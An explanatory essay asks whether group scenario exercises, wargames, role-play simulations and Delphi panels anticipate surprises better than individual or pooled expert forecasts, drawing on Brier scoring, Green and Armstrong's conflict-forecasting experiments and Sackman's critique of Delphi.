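# Do Group Scenario Exercises Foresee Surprises Better Than Individual Expert Forecasters?

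## What counts as foreseeing a surprise, and how the methods differ

Organisations can use two broad kinds of method to plan for an uncertain future. In group scenario exercises, people meet to imagine how events might unfold by writing alternative futures, playing the parties to a crisis, or arguing about which developments matter. In forecasting tournaments, people put probabilities on precisely worded questions, often working alone, and the organisers combine and score the answers. Both have roots in national security. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, trace scenario planning to the early nuclear age, when military history offered no precedent. The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 under IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

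Supporters of group scenario exercises say that these bring to light dangers nobody had thought of, while supporters of forecasting tournaments can point to measured accuracy. The two methods are hard to compare because scenario workshops produce stories rather than scores, and their organisers usually say the stories were never predictions. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, found that people who practise "foresight" (scenario work and its relatives) have shown little interest in checking its accuracy. Their evaluations mostly count publications, satisfied participants and endorsements from officials. The National Academy of Public Administration's *The Value of Strategic Foresight* (2016) argues that the benefits, such as a better eye for change, are indirect and harder to measure than a forecast's accuracy. That may well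 be true, but it leaves the claim that group exercises reveal unforeseen dangers largely untested.

### Omitted and underrated developments

A surprise can be either an omitted development, which nobody had listed or asked about, or an underrated one, which people had listed or asked about but given too low a probability. More imagination might prevent omissions. Avoiding underrating requires more accurate probability estimates, and more imagination could even make it worse.

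In a 1987 essay on war games, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling thought this was the one respect in which games beat analysis in principle, since an opponent makes moves that a player had not thought of. This is a good argument for involving more than one person, but a weaker one for putting them in a room together, because a hundred people writing separate lists would also come up with things that others in the group had missed.

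People are bad at noticing what is missing from a list. In the experiment *Fault Trees*, participants judged diagrams of reasons a car might not start. Each diagram had four to eight branches, including one for "all other problems". Participants were quite insensitive to what the experimenters had left out.

Groups that meet to widen their view can have the same trouble. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright describe a scenario workshop they ran with directors of a European bank's mortgage business. The directors settled on two clusters of uncertainty, one around older customers with interest-only mortgages and one around the future of mortgage brokers. The American sub-prime collapse was only months away, but nothing in the discussion pointed to it, and the bank was considering increasing its sub-prime lending. Goodwin and Wright say they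 do not know whether inviting awkward outsiders would have brought the collapse into the discussion.

An underrated development is one that someone has considered and dismissed. Thomas Schelling described how this happens in a foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). Schelling wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency they have not considered seriously looks strange and therefore seems unlikely, so they don't give it serious consideration. There is thus no sharp line between underrating an event and failing to think of it, because an event that someone considered for ten seconds in a meeting is close to one that never came up.

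Even a good probability estimate does not prevent a surprise unless someone acts on it. Schelling's list of the ways governments are surprised includes intelligence too sensitive to give to those who need it, an alarm that rang so often that someone disconnected it, and a watchman who fears a reprimand for waking a superior. In each case the government had the idea and the evidence. Thinking of an event, judging how likely it is and acting on that judgement are separate achievements, and a method can deserve credit for one without the others. An exercise that described a disaster in detail did foresee something, even if nobody acted on its report.

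### How each method works

Scenario planning means building several plausible stories of the future and testing plans against them, usually without attaching probabilities. In the most familiar version, planners pick two critical uncertainties, take the extreme values of each and combine them into four possible worlds. Then they "backcast", which means asking what would have had to happen to produce one of those worlds. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of four futures for China in 2050 from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The futures range from "triumphant" to "imploding" and fit roughly on a grid of strong or weak political leadership against a strong or weak economy. Scoblic and Tetlock also point out that a set of futures covering rise, fall and everything between gives a policymaker little basis for choosing.

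A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Anonymity is meant to keep senior or outspoken experts from swaying the others. After each round, a coordinator sends back a summary of the answers, sometimes with the reasons behind them, and the experts may revise theirs. The rounds stop when the answers settle. RAND developed the method in the 1950s to forecast how technology would affect warfare.

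In a wargame or tabletop exercise, people play the parties to a crisis or conflict and respond to each other's moves. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts the wargaming specialist Peter Perla's definition, in which a wargame involves no actual forces and the players' decisions shape the sequence of events, which then shapes their next decisions. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argued that a game can indicate possibilities and links of cause and effect but can never be truly predictive. Most games run only once, and the profession had no accepted criteria for telling a sound game from a worthless one. In simulated interaction, a related but more ambitious method, groups act out a real conflict and researchers take the decision they reach as the forecast.

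A forecasting tournament begins with carefully worded questions. Scoblic and Tetlock describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if an all-knowing seer could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. Forecasters then give probabilities, often revising them as news comes in, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Organisers can also combine many people's separate answers into a single probability, called an aggregated individual forecast. Superforecasters are people whom organisers have picked for their top records in earlier tournaments. Unaided judgement, by contrast, is a prediction that one person makes without any structured method, and much expert commentary is of this kind.

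### Two contrasts in one question

A comparison of group scenario exercises with individual expert forecasters varies both whether people work together or alone and whether they produce a story or a probability.

| | Stories, moves and lists of possibilities | Probabilities, estimates and predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **People exchange views or moves** | Scenario workshop; wargame or tabletop exercise; simulated interaction | Delphi panel; team of tournament forecasters |
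| **People work alone** | Scenario by a single author | Unaided judgement; aggregated individual forecast |

People usually compare the top left of this table with the bottom right. If a wargame beats a lone expert, that comparison can't show whether working in a group or acting out the events made the difference. All four cells have real examples. Herman Kahn, the RAND physicist who made scenarios famous, wrote them as thought experiments, and the best tournament forecasters often work in teams. Simulated interaction doesn't fit neatly into the table, because participants act out a story but researchers treat the ending as a prediction. That makes it easier to test than an ordinary wargame.

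Whether people tell stories or assign probabilities affects how likely they judge events to be, as well as which events they imagine. Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, because every added event also has to happen. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of a reader who thinks a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. The first can't be more likely, because the second includes it. A workshop that draws attention to a neglected development may therefore lead participants to overestimate how likely that development is.

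### Scoring probabilities

Tournaments mostly use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for any other), squared it, and added up the squares over all the possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no question with a forecast *f* that the event will happen, the two gaps are the same size, so the sum comes to

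Brier score = 2 × (*f* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average over many questions runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.5. Brier's illustration was a set of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who simply said 30% each time would have scored 0.42.

That 30% is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events occur as often as the stated probabilities imply. Forecasts can be informative but badly calibrated. In a longer series of 85 forecasts that Brier examined, rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it rained only half the time when the forecasters put the chance at 80% or more. Good calibration can also require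 very little foresight. Goodwin and Wright note that anyone can give a perfectly calibrated probability for a set of lottery numbers.

Suppose one person forecasts 20% and another 60%. Under this formula, if the event happens they score 1.28 and 0.32, an average of 0.80, while the midpoint forecast of 40% scores 0.72. If it does not happen, their average score is 0.40 and the midpoint scores 0.32. Either way, the averaged forecast gets a lower, and so better, score than the forecasters do on average, even if they never talk to each other. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that this holds for proper scores generally, meaning scores under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Outperforming the typical expert is therefore an easy test for a group exercise. A harder test is whether it outperforms the average of the same experts' separate forecasts.

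The Brier score does not distinguish well between forecasts of rare events. If a type of event happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 3% scores 2 × 0.97² = 1.8818 when it happens and 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.0958. A forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.1000, which is only slightly different, although the difference between 3% and 10% matters a lot to anyone buying insurance. A forecaster who always says 0%, ruling the event out, also averages 0.1000.

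Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, objects on these grounds. For an event with a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than one of 25%, although the first is refuted one time in ten and the second is only somewhat too high. The problem is more striking for rarer events. An alternative, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecaster who said 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs. Most of the tournament evidence nevertheless uses Brier scores.

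Luck adds to the difficulty. MacKay compares a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off with an imaginary one who knows the true chances. On questions with close to even odds, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. By the same reasoning, it would take more than 800 independent questions for the gap between the 3% and 10% forecasters above to reach two standard deviations, the conventional threshold for ruling out chance, and no one has a record of 800 comparable geopolitical shocks.

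Tournament designers have tended to avoid the problem by leaving out very unlikely events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that IARPA's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. That is sensible if the aim is to find out who forecasts well, but it means that the best-known evidence for tournaments covers few of the unlikely events that many surprises come from.

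Scores from different tournaments also need to be compared with care. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), an account of a later competition, uses Brier's 0-to-2 scale and averages scores over every day that a question was open, so a forecaster gains by being right early. Other organisations use a 0-to-1 scale, which halves the scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives superforecasters a score of 0.086 on that scale, equivalent to 0.172 on Brier's. MacKay warns that even scores on the same scale cannot be compared fairly if they come from sets of questions with different base rates.

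### Scoring a list of possibilities

A scenario exercise without probabilities has no Brier score, but an evaluator can count how many of its listed developments occurred. In a hypothetical example, an exercise lists 40 developments that might occur over the next five years. In that time, 20 notable developments occur, 5 of which were on the list. The exercise anticipated 5 of the 20 notable developments, or 25%, and 5 of the 40 on its list, or 12.5%, came true.

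We can't judge the exercise from these figures alone. If the participants gave each item a one-in-twenty chance, they should have expected about two to come true, and five is impressive. If they thought the items were likely, five is dismal. The exercise could also have caught more developments by listing more items. With 400 entries it might have caught 15 of the 20, but planners would also have received 385 that never happened. Vague entries can raise the number of hits without lengthening the list, since "a financial crisis" is far easier to hit than a particular crisis in a particular market.

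The most useful check on a workshop's predictions would be a comparison list written by one person. Suppose a workshop lists 40 developments and 5 come true. If an analyst working alone for an afternoon with old newspapers also listed 40 and got 5 right, the workshop added nothing to the count, however vivid its hits look afterwards. If the analyst got only one right, the workshop's better result would need explaining. Few exercises have such a list, and it would have to be written beforehand, because someone who already knows what happened cannot write an honest one.

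The public hears about the hits but not the other 35 items. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how badly this can mislead. They drew 10,000 random values and compared an ideal forecaster, who knew everything knowable about each draw, with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to the ideal forecast every time. Across all the draws, the ideal forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But on the highest 5% of values, the ideal forecaster missed by 1.35 and the extremist by only 1.16. Anyone who checks forecasts only after a catastrophe will therefore end up rewarding people who always predict catastrophe. Starting from a pandemic or a war and looking for the exercise that described it has the same problem.

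Memory also biases the record. Wohlstetter compared people looking back on Pearl Harbor to readers who start a detective story at the last page and then easily pick out the clues. Most accounts lose the confusion of the time, and the true signals stand out. Psychologists call the individual version hindsight bias. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew an outcome judged it to have been more foreseeable than people who did not. The laboratory effect is less secure than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. Wohlstetter's point holds without the laboratory effect, because historians and journalists quote the warnings that proved right.

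Tournaments largely avoid this problem because the questions and probabilities are recorded before the event, but they score forecasters only on the questions asked. Suppose that, in the invented case, a tournament had asked its forecasters about the same 40 developments. The scores would show whether they gave higher probabilities to the 5 that came true than to the 35 that did not. The 15 notable developments that nobody listed would not affect the scores, whether or not a forecaster had privately expected them. Goodwin and Wright make the same point about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Someone has to think of the event before a contract can exist. A tournament's excellent average score is therefore evidence of how well its forecasters weigh the possibilities they are given, but whether those include the important ones depends on whoever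 wrote the questions.

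## Students acting out conflicts against experts predicting them

Much of the evidence on simulated interaction comes from J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the Wharton School, and Kesten Green, who began his experiments in New Zealand. They found that students who acted out a conflict correctly predicted its outcome about twice as often as experts who read about it.

### How the experiments worked

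*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three methods of forecasting the decisions made in six real conflicts. Each method used the same short descriptions of the conflicts, most with the names changed, and the same lists of three to six possible decisions. A forecast counted as correct if it matched the decision the real parties made.

Students using unaided judgement read about a conflict and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email. Green wrote to 558 of them and got forecasts from 21, who were unpaid and spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

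In the simulated interactions, each student received one role and read it before reading about the conflict. The students then put on name badges, met the other parties and negotiated, usually for up to an hour. Their decision was the forecast. If they ran out of time, they wrote down what they thought the group would have decided.

Erev and colleagues and Paul Goodwin suggested in separate published commentaries that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better than others. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, had instead complained that the original design favoured the game theorists.

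Green also dropped one of the first six conflicts, in which the directors of a drug company decide what to do about a drug that regulators want off the market. He left it out because the directors never meet the other side. It was also the only conflict in which the game theorists did better than the role-players (84% to 76%). Including it would raise the game theorists' overall average from 31% to 37% and the role-players' from 62% to 63%, so the omission explains little of the gap.

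### The Euphrates dispute of 1975

One of the new conflicts was between Syria and Iraq. Syria had built a dam across the Euphrates and started filling the reservoir, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq. Participants read a disguised version in which two poor, dry countries, "Midistan" (Syria) and "Deltaland" (Iraq), argue over the "River Fluvium". *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reprints the briefing. Deltaland says three million of its farmers are at risk, and Midistan says Deltaland has refused to negotiate in good faith. Midistan closes its airspace to Deltaland's aircraft and orders one of its consulates to shut. By 2 June both armies have moved troops to the border and Deltaland has threatened to bomb the dam. A rich neighbour, "Concordia" (Saudi Arabia), calls a meeting for the next day.

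Each simulation had five roles: a foreign minister and a general for each country, and a minister from Concordia as mediator. The minister and general on each side discussed their aims in private and then joined the meeting. It had to end with one of three statements:

- Midistan will release more water.
- Deltaland has ordered the bombing of the dam.
- Deltaland has declared war.

In reality, Syria released more water. Nine of the ten simulations ended that way, while six of the eight game theorists and 18 of the 35 students using unaided judgement predicted it. Guessing would have been right a third of the time.

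The role-players did best, but with so few forecasts their lead over the game theorists means little. One more correct answer would have taken the game theorists from 75% to 88%. The list of possible outcomes may also have helped the role-players, because it had only one peaceful outcome and no entry for talks that broke down without a war or a bombing. Five students with a mediator may find it easier to agree on releasing water than two hostile governments would.

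### Results across eight conflicts

Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked audiences how accurate they expected each method to be. They received 77 usable answers from academics, students, conflict practitioners and others. The median guesses were 30% for students' unaided judgement, 40% for student role-players and 50% for game theorists.

The table gives the percentages of correct forecasts. The last two columns come from Green and Armstrong's 2004 study, in which 66 people with relevant expertise, such as specialists in conflict management, forecast the same eight conflicts. Some used unaided judgement and others used structured analogies, a method in which forecasters compare the conflict with similar past cases.

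| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Students, simulated interaction | Other experts, unaided | Other experts, structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest (Dutch artists occupy a museum) | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 | 10 | 27 |
| 55% Pay Plan (American football players threaten to strike) | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 | 18 | 57 |
| Distribution Channel (a manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets) | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 | 38 | 50 |
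| Telco Takeover (a hostile bid for a telephone company) | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Zenith Investment (a steelmaker considers new plants) | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 | 36 | 38 |
| Personal Grievance (an employee disputes her pay grade) | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 | 31 | 36 |
| Water Dispute (Syria and Iraq) | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses Dispute (hospital pay talks) | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 | 73 | 57 |
| **Average of the eight** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 | 32 | 46 |
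| **Number of forecasts** | | 354 | 101 | 105 | 106 | 97 |

Role-players beat both the game theorists and the unaided students in all eight conflicts. Experience did not help the game theorists. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, and the rest were right 29% of the time. Green also had five people rate how useful each possible answer would have been to someone planning ahead, because a forecast that is wrong but close can still be useful. On a ten-point scale, the role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6 and the game theorists' averaged 4.3, barely above the 4.1 expected from picking at random.

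Role-players did worst on Artists Protest. The artists wanted the Dutch government to buy their work indefinitely and relax its entry rules, and the government gave in. Only 4 of the 14 role-play forecasts predicted this. The most common forecast was a compromise in which the government extended its support to two or three years. The game theorists' most common answer was also a compromise, and Green gave both the same partial credit for coming close to the real decision. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends using the share of sessions that end in a given decision as its probability. By that measure, the role-plays gave the artists' victory a 29% chance, so they still underrated it, but by much less than the game theorists, only 6% of whom predicted it.

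The number of separate simulations is probably smaller than 105. Armstrong says that a simulation with two parties gives two highly correlated forecasts, one from each side. Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, counts 492 role-players in total. Without those in the five conflicts that Green ran himself, about two people remain for each of the 36 forecasts in the three conflicts taken from Armstrong's earlier work. Those 36 forecasts therefore seem to have come from about 18 simulations.

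### Would pooling the individual forecasts have closed the gap?

Green also combined each method's forecasts by taking the most common answer for each conflict. The role-players' most common answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts, all except Artists Protest, while the game theorists' was right in three.

Green did not report how many disputes the unaided students would have forecast correctly if their answers had been pooled, but the table shows that it would have been between two and five out of eight, compared with seven for the role-players. More than half of the students chose the right answer in the Water and Nurses disputes, so their pooled forecast would have been correct in both. In Artists Protest, 55% Pay Plan and Distribution Channel, so few were right that some wrong answer must have been more popular. The table doesn't show whether the right answer was the most popular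 in the other three. By the same reasoning, pooling would have given the unaided experts at most five correct answers.

Pooling predictions doesn't help much here because it works by cancelling out errors in different directions. If most people make the same mistake, such as assuming that a government will never give in to artists, adding more people makes the wrong answer look more certain.

This is a fairly weak form of pooling, however. Unlike in forecasting tournaments, nearly everyone picked a single outcome instead of giving probabilities, and nobody had selected the forecasters for their past accuracy. None of these experiments included superforecasters.

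Armstrong describes one case in which a role-play was no more accurate than opinion polls. Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University have held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of power will nominate for US president. From 1936, when polling began, to 1984, the convention was right 8 times out of 12. Picking whoever led the polls at the time was also right 8 times. Armstrong concludes that role-playing works best when only a few parties interact, since a conflict with many parties is hard to reproduce.

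### What acting out a conflict adds

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested whether role-players did better just because they thought harder about how each side saw the dispute. They asked people to consider how each party would view the situation and then predict the decision, without acting anything out. The participants were 27 naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers classed as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour, classed as novices. Across nine conflicts, the experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, against 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who took on the roles and interacted were right 60% of the time.

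Imagining the other side's point of view did not help much, and an earlier test by Armstrong suggests that discussing it does not help either. He gave role descriptions for Distribution Channel and Artists Protest to 48 pairs of people and asked each pair to discuss the conflict from the parties' perspectives before predicting the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of pairs without role descriptions, only 3% of whom were right in each conflict. These pairs worked together and still predicted poorly, so putting people together does not by itself explain the role-players' success, which seems to come from facing someone who wants something different.

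Armstrong's explanation is that a forecaster has to guess one side's first move, the other side's reply, and so on. A forecaster with an 80% chance of guessing each move correctly would get a sequence of five moves right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real problem is less severe because different sequences can lead to the same decision. Still, role-players see the replies instead of having to guess them.

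Playing a role may change people's behaviour more than they expect, which could partly explain why students can react as a Syrian general or a union leader would. In the drug company case, Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, and 2% said they would keep selling the drug and fight the regulators. When he had 83 groups play the company's board, 76% chose to do that, as the real company had, and none withdrew the drug.

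A study by Brief and colleagues, which Armstrong reports, suggests that decisions depend on meeting as a group as well as on playing a role. They asked 44 people to play a director who could not attend a board meeting and had to send in a vote, and 39% voted to withdraw a drug from the market. When participants met as boards, none of the boards decided to withdraw it. The members of each board were all on the same side, so interaction may influence decisions in ways other than revealing an opponent's moves.

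Armstrong was one of two editors negotiating a new contract with their journal's publisher. He was confident that the two sides would reach a deal, but the talks broke down. When he later gave the case to others, 12% of those asked for an opinion predicted the breakdown, while 42% of the role-plays ended in one.

### Structured analogies, a rival that needs no role-players

Green and Armstrong's structured analogies method is meant to help an individual expert make better use of what they already know. The expert lists past conflicts that resemble the current one, rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which of the possible decisions each past outcome matches. An administrator then uses the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. By design, the forecast does not use the expert's own opinion about what will happen.

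Green and Armstrong give an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a small team on a new school curriculum. The team predicted that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, who had long experience with such projects, to think about similar teams. The member recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The member had known the base rate but had not used it in his own prediction.

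In the eight conflicts, forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts. Accuracy rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. This is almost as accurate as the role-players, but it is based on only 23 forecasts. Experts who discussed the conflict with other people did no better than those who worked alone (42% and 44%). In 22 cases, an expert's prediction went against the analogies they had listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time.

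Some of this advantage may come from who used the method. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and they counted experts who couldn't think of any analogy as unaided. People who can recall several similar conflicts may simply know more about conflicts. Even so, the results suggest that an expert's first guess can be improved without a group. One well-informed person with a good procedure may achieve most of the improvement a group would, without recruiting and briefing several students for every forecast.

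### The choice of conflicts and the lists of answers

Armstrong himself warns that researchers who study past conflicts may pick the ones whose outcomes would have surprised experts, which makes expert judgement look worse than it usually is. The table gives some reason to worry about this. In the three conflicts from Armstrong's earlier work (Artists Protest, 55% Pay Plan and Distribution Channel), unaided students were right 11% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing and 55% for role-players. In the other five conflicts, unaided students averaged 43% and role-players 66%. The gap falls from 44 percentage points to 23, which is still large. Unaided judgement was "no better than chance" overall only because the average includes the three earlier conflicts, in which it was far worse than chance.

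Green checked for a similar bias against the game theorists by comparing the four conflicts they found easiest with the four they found hardest. Role-playing reduced their error rate by almost the same proportion in both halves, 49% and 45%. That is reassuring, but eight conflicts are a small sample.

The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Green wrote in 2005 that he could find no research besides his own and Armstrong's that compared the accuracy of reasonable methods for forecasting decisions in conflicts. Armstrong was not neutral about the results. He wrote in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that he had worked on forecasting since 1960 and had never come across a method that improved so much on the alternatives. Hindsight is less likely to have affected one of the eight conflicts, the American football dispute. Armstrong's team wrote it up before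 negotiations began, and he published a prediction of a strike in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* in July 1982, before the players walked out. An insurance company was then selling policies based on a much lower probability of a strike.

The biggest limitation of these experiments as evidence about surprises is that participants chose from lists of possible decisions. In six of the eight conflicts, the researchers drew up the list after the conflict was over, so someone who could know the outcome had made sure the list included it. The role-players could see the list as they negotiated, and Green told them that they would have to match their decision to one of its entries. The experiments therefore show that role-playing helps people choose among possibilities that someone else has thought of, including ones that might otherwise be underrated, but they don't test whether it helps people think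 of developments missing from the list.

The wording of the list of possible outcomes can also change who looks accurate. In the football dispute, 88% of the game theorists expected a strike, but they were evenly divided over whether it would be short, medium or long. Only "long" counted as correct, so they scored 29%. Their forecast was still very good for a team owner who only wanted to know whether there would be a strike.

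Armstrong suggests that role-players who are free to reach any decision might come up with outcomes that experts had not considered. This is plausible, and supporters of wargames generally claim it, but he gives no test of it. The closest evidence in Green's work is a story from Contact Energy, a New Zealand power company whose executives acted out how the generating companies would behave in a new electricity market. The behaviour they produced was so far from what they expected that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had been right and that ignoring it had hurt them, but this is one person's memory of a single exercise.

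## Delphi panels against individual estimates and crowd forecasts

Most of the experts in Green and Armstrong's experiments predicted alone, while the role-players met and negotiated. Members of a Delphi panel never meet, but they learn what the others think, and often why. If other people's reasons improve a forecast, a Delphi panel should do better than the plain average of its members' first answers.

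### How agreement forms over the rounds

Sackman (1975), in *Delphi Critique*, describes the conventional procedure in more detail. The study director, the panellists or both may supply the questionnaire items. After the first round, the director sends the panellists the median answer and usually a measure of the answers' spread. The director may also ask panellists whose answers fall outside the middle half to justify them, and may pass on their comments before the next round.

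A hypothetical panel of five must estimate the percentage of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that the figure was 4.1% in 1900. The right answer is about 12.4%. The table shows the panelists' first answers and three ways the second round might go.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve | Median | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10 | 13 | 18 | 20 | 25 | 18 | 15 points |
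| Round 2, if they see only the median | 14 | 15.5 | 18 | 19 | 21.5 | 18 | 7.5 points |
| Round 2, if Eve's comment persuades them | 15 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 7 points |
| Round 2, if Ben's comment persuades them | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 18 | 14 | 7 points |

In the first version, the director sends back only the median, and all the panelists move their estimates halfway towards it. The spread halves and the median stays the same. The panel looks much more certain of its answer, although nobody has learned anything about the American population.

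In the second version, Eve explains that people live much longer than they did in 1900 and that the baby boomers are getting old. This sounds right to Ana, Ben and Chloe, so they raise their estimates and the median moves further from the truth. In the third version, Ben points out that the oldest baby boomers were only 54 in 2000, and the median falls to 14%.

Panelists agree about equally in all three second rounds, but the medians are 5.6, 7.6 and 1.6 points from the right answer. The simple average of the five first answers is 17.2%, or 4.8 points off. The Delphi panel beats that average only if the person who knows something useful also writes the comment that persuades the others.

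Some versions of the method let panellists talk to each other. In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which dates from the 1990s, a moderator leads a discussion between two rounds of ratings. i2Insights' *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (2023) notes that panellists lose their anonymity, because the discussion usually takes place in person, and that panels are limited to about 18 people. A "Delphi workshop" may therefore be much like an ordinary meeting.

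### Sackman's case against Delphi

According to RAND's current guidance, a Delphi panel aims to produce a group consensus "which is used as a form of evidence". Harold Sackman, who worked at RAND, thought it was very poor evidence. After examining about 150 Delphi studies and compiling roughly 200 criticisms, he concluded in his RAND report *Delphi Assessment* (1974) that conventional Delphi was unreliable and unvalidated in principle and probably in practice. He wanted organisations to stop using it until experiments had shown that it worked.

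Sackman's best argument was that Delphi panels converge for the same reason as people in experiments that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif's subjects sat in a dark room and watched a fixed point of light, which seems to drift because there is nothing to compare it with. People who judged the movement alone gave quite different estimates. Once they heard each other's estimates, they settled on a common figure within a few sessions, although the light had not moved. Delphi panels also do most of their converging within three or four rounds.

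A finding by Norman Dalkey, one of the method's two inventors according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, supports him. Dalkey reported in 1969 that panellists came to agree just as much when they were sent back only the medians as when they were also sent reasons. We'd expect this if panellists were mostly following each other rather than the arguments.

Reporting only the final round can also hide how little the panel knew. Sackman cites a 1971 questionnaire by Baran about a future service for recording financial transactions. First-round guesses ranged from one cent to $100 for the average transaction, and from 5% to 90% for the share of the market the service would reach within five years of its launch. Sackman says most investigators do not report the spread of first-round answers, so their readers cannot tell how much the panelists disagreed at the start.

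Sackman also argued that experts forecast no better than other people, but his evidence for this is weaker. It shows that the two groups gave similar answers, which could both be wrong. In a 1972 study of future communication services in the home, Bedford gave a long questionnaire to 25 housewives and 26 experts and found few differences in their answers. Sackman's graduate students put the events from a 1964 RAND Delphi study in much the same order as the experts had, with a typical rank correlation of about 0.70 (1 would be a perfect match), but they had the advantage of answering about six years later.

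In 1950, Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick checked predictions from 26 people on 152 questions against events. The better-informed half scored 56% on short-term predictions and the others 50%, a gap that could be due to chance. If laypeople match experts, organisations could save money by recruiting laypeople, but the rounds of feedback could still be useful.

The studies then available did not settle whether Delphi was better than a meeting. For his 1966 dissertation, Campbell had groups of graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators, and the Delphi groups beat the groups that met. Sackman objected that Campbell had given the meetings no leader and a fixed time for each indicator. Campbell also did not check whether extending past trends would have done as well as either method. In 1970, Farquhar found that groups meeting face to face did substantially better than Delphi groups on a complicated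 software estimate.

Sackman admitted that he had "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable. He had shown that agreement on a Delphi panel is not a sign of accuracy. Experiments were still needed to determine whether Delphi answers were less accurate than those from other methods.

### Delphi against the plain average

Later experiments were more favorable to Delphi. Graefe and Armstrong report in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010) that a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found Delphi more accurate than unstructured group discussion in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. That answers part of Sackman's criticism. But Delphi's advantage over unstructured discussion matters little if averaging everyone's first answers would also have been more accurate than discussion.

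Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment included this harder test. They recruited 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania and assigned them at random to 44 groups, nearly all of four to six people. Eleven groups used each of four methods:

- **Face-to-face meeting.** The students sat round a table and agreed on an answer.
- **Nominal group.** The students wrote down estimates alone, discussed them, and then wrote final estimates alone. The median was the group's answer.
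- **Delphi.** The students typed in estimates and any comments, saw everyone else's without names, and answered once more. The median was again the group's answer.
- **Prediction market.** The students traded play-money contracts, and the last price was the group's answer.

All the groups gave percentages in answer to ten factual questions, including the one about older Americans. The next table gives each method's average error and shows how it compares with the members' earlier estimates. "Better" and "worse" refer only to statistically significant differences.

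| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Against members' separate first estimates | Against the plain average of those estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Better overall and on all ten questions | Better overall and on three questions |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | Better overall and on eight questions | No clear difference overall; better on three questions, worse on one |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | Better overall and on four questions | No clear difference overall; better on two questions |
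| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 | Not measured | Not measured |

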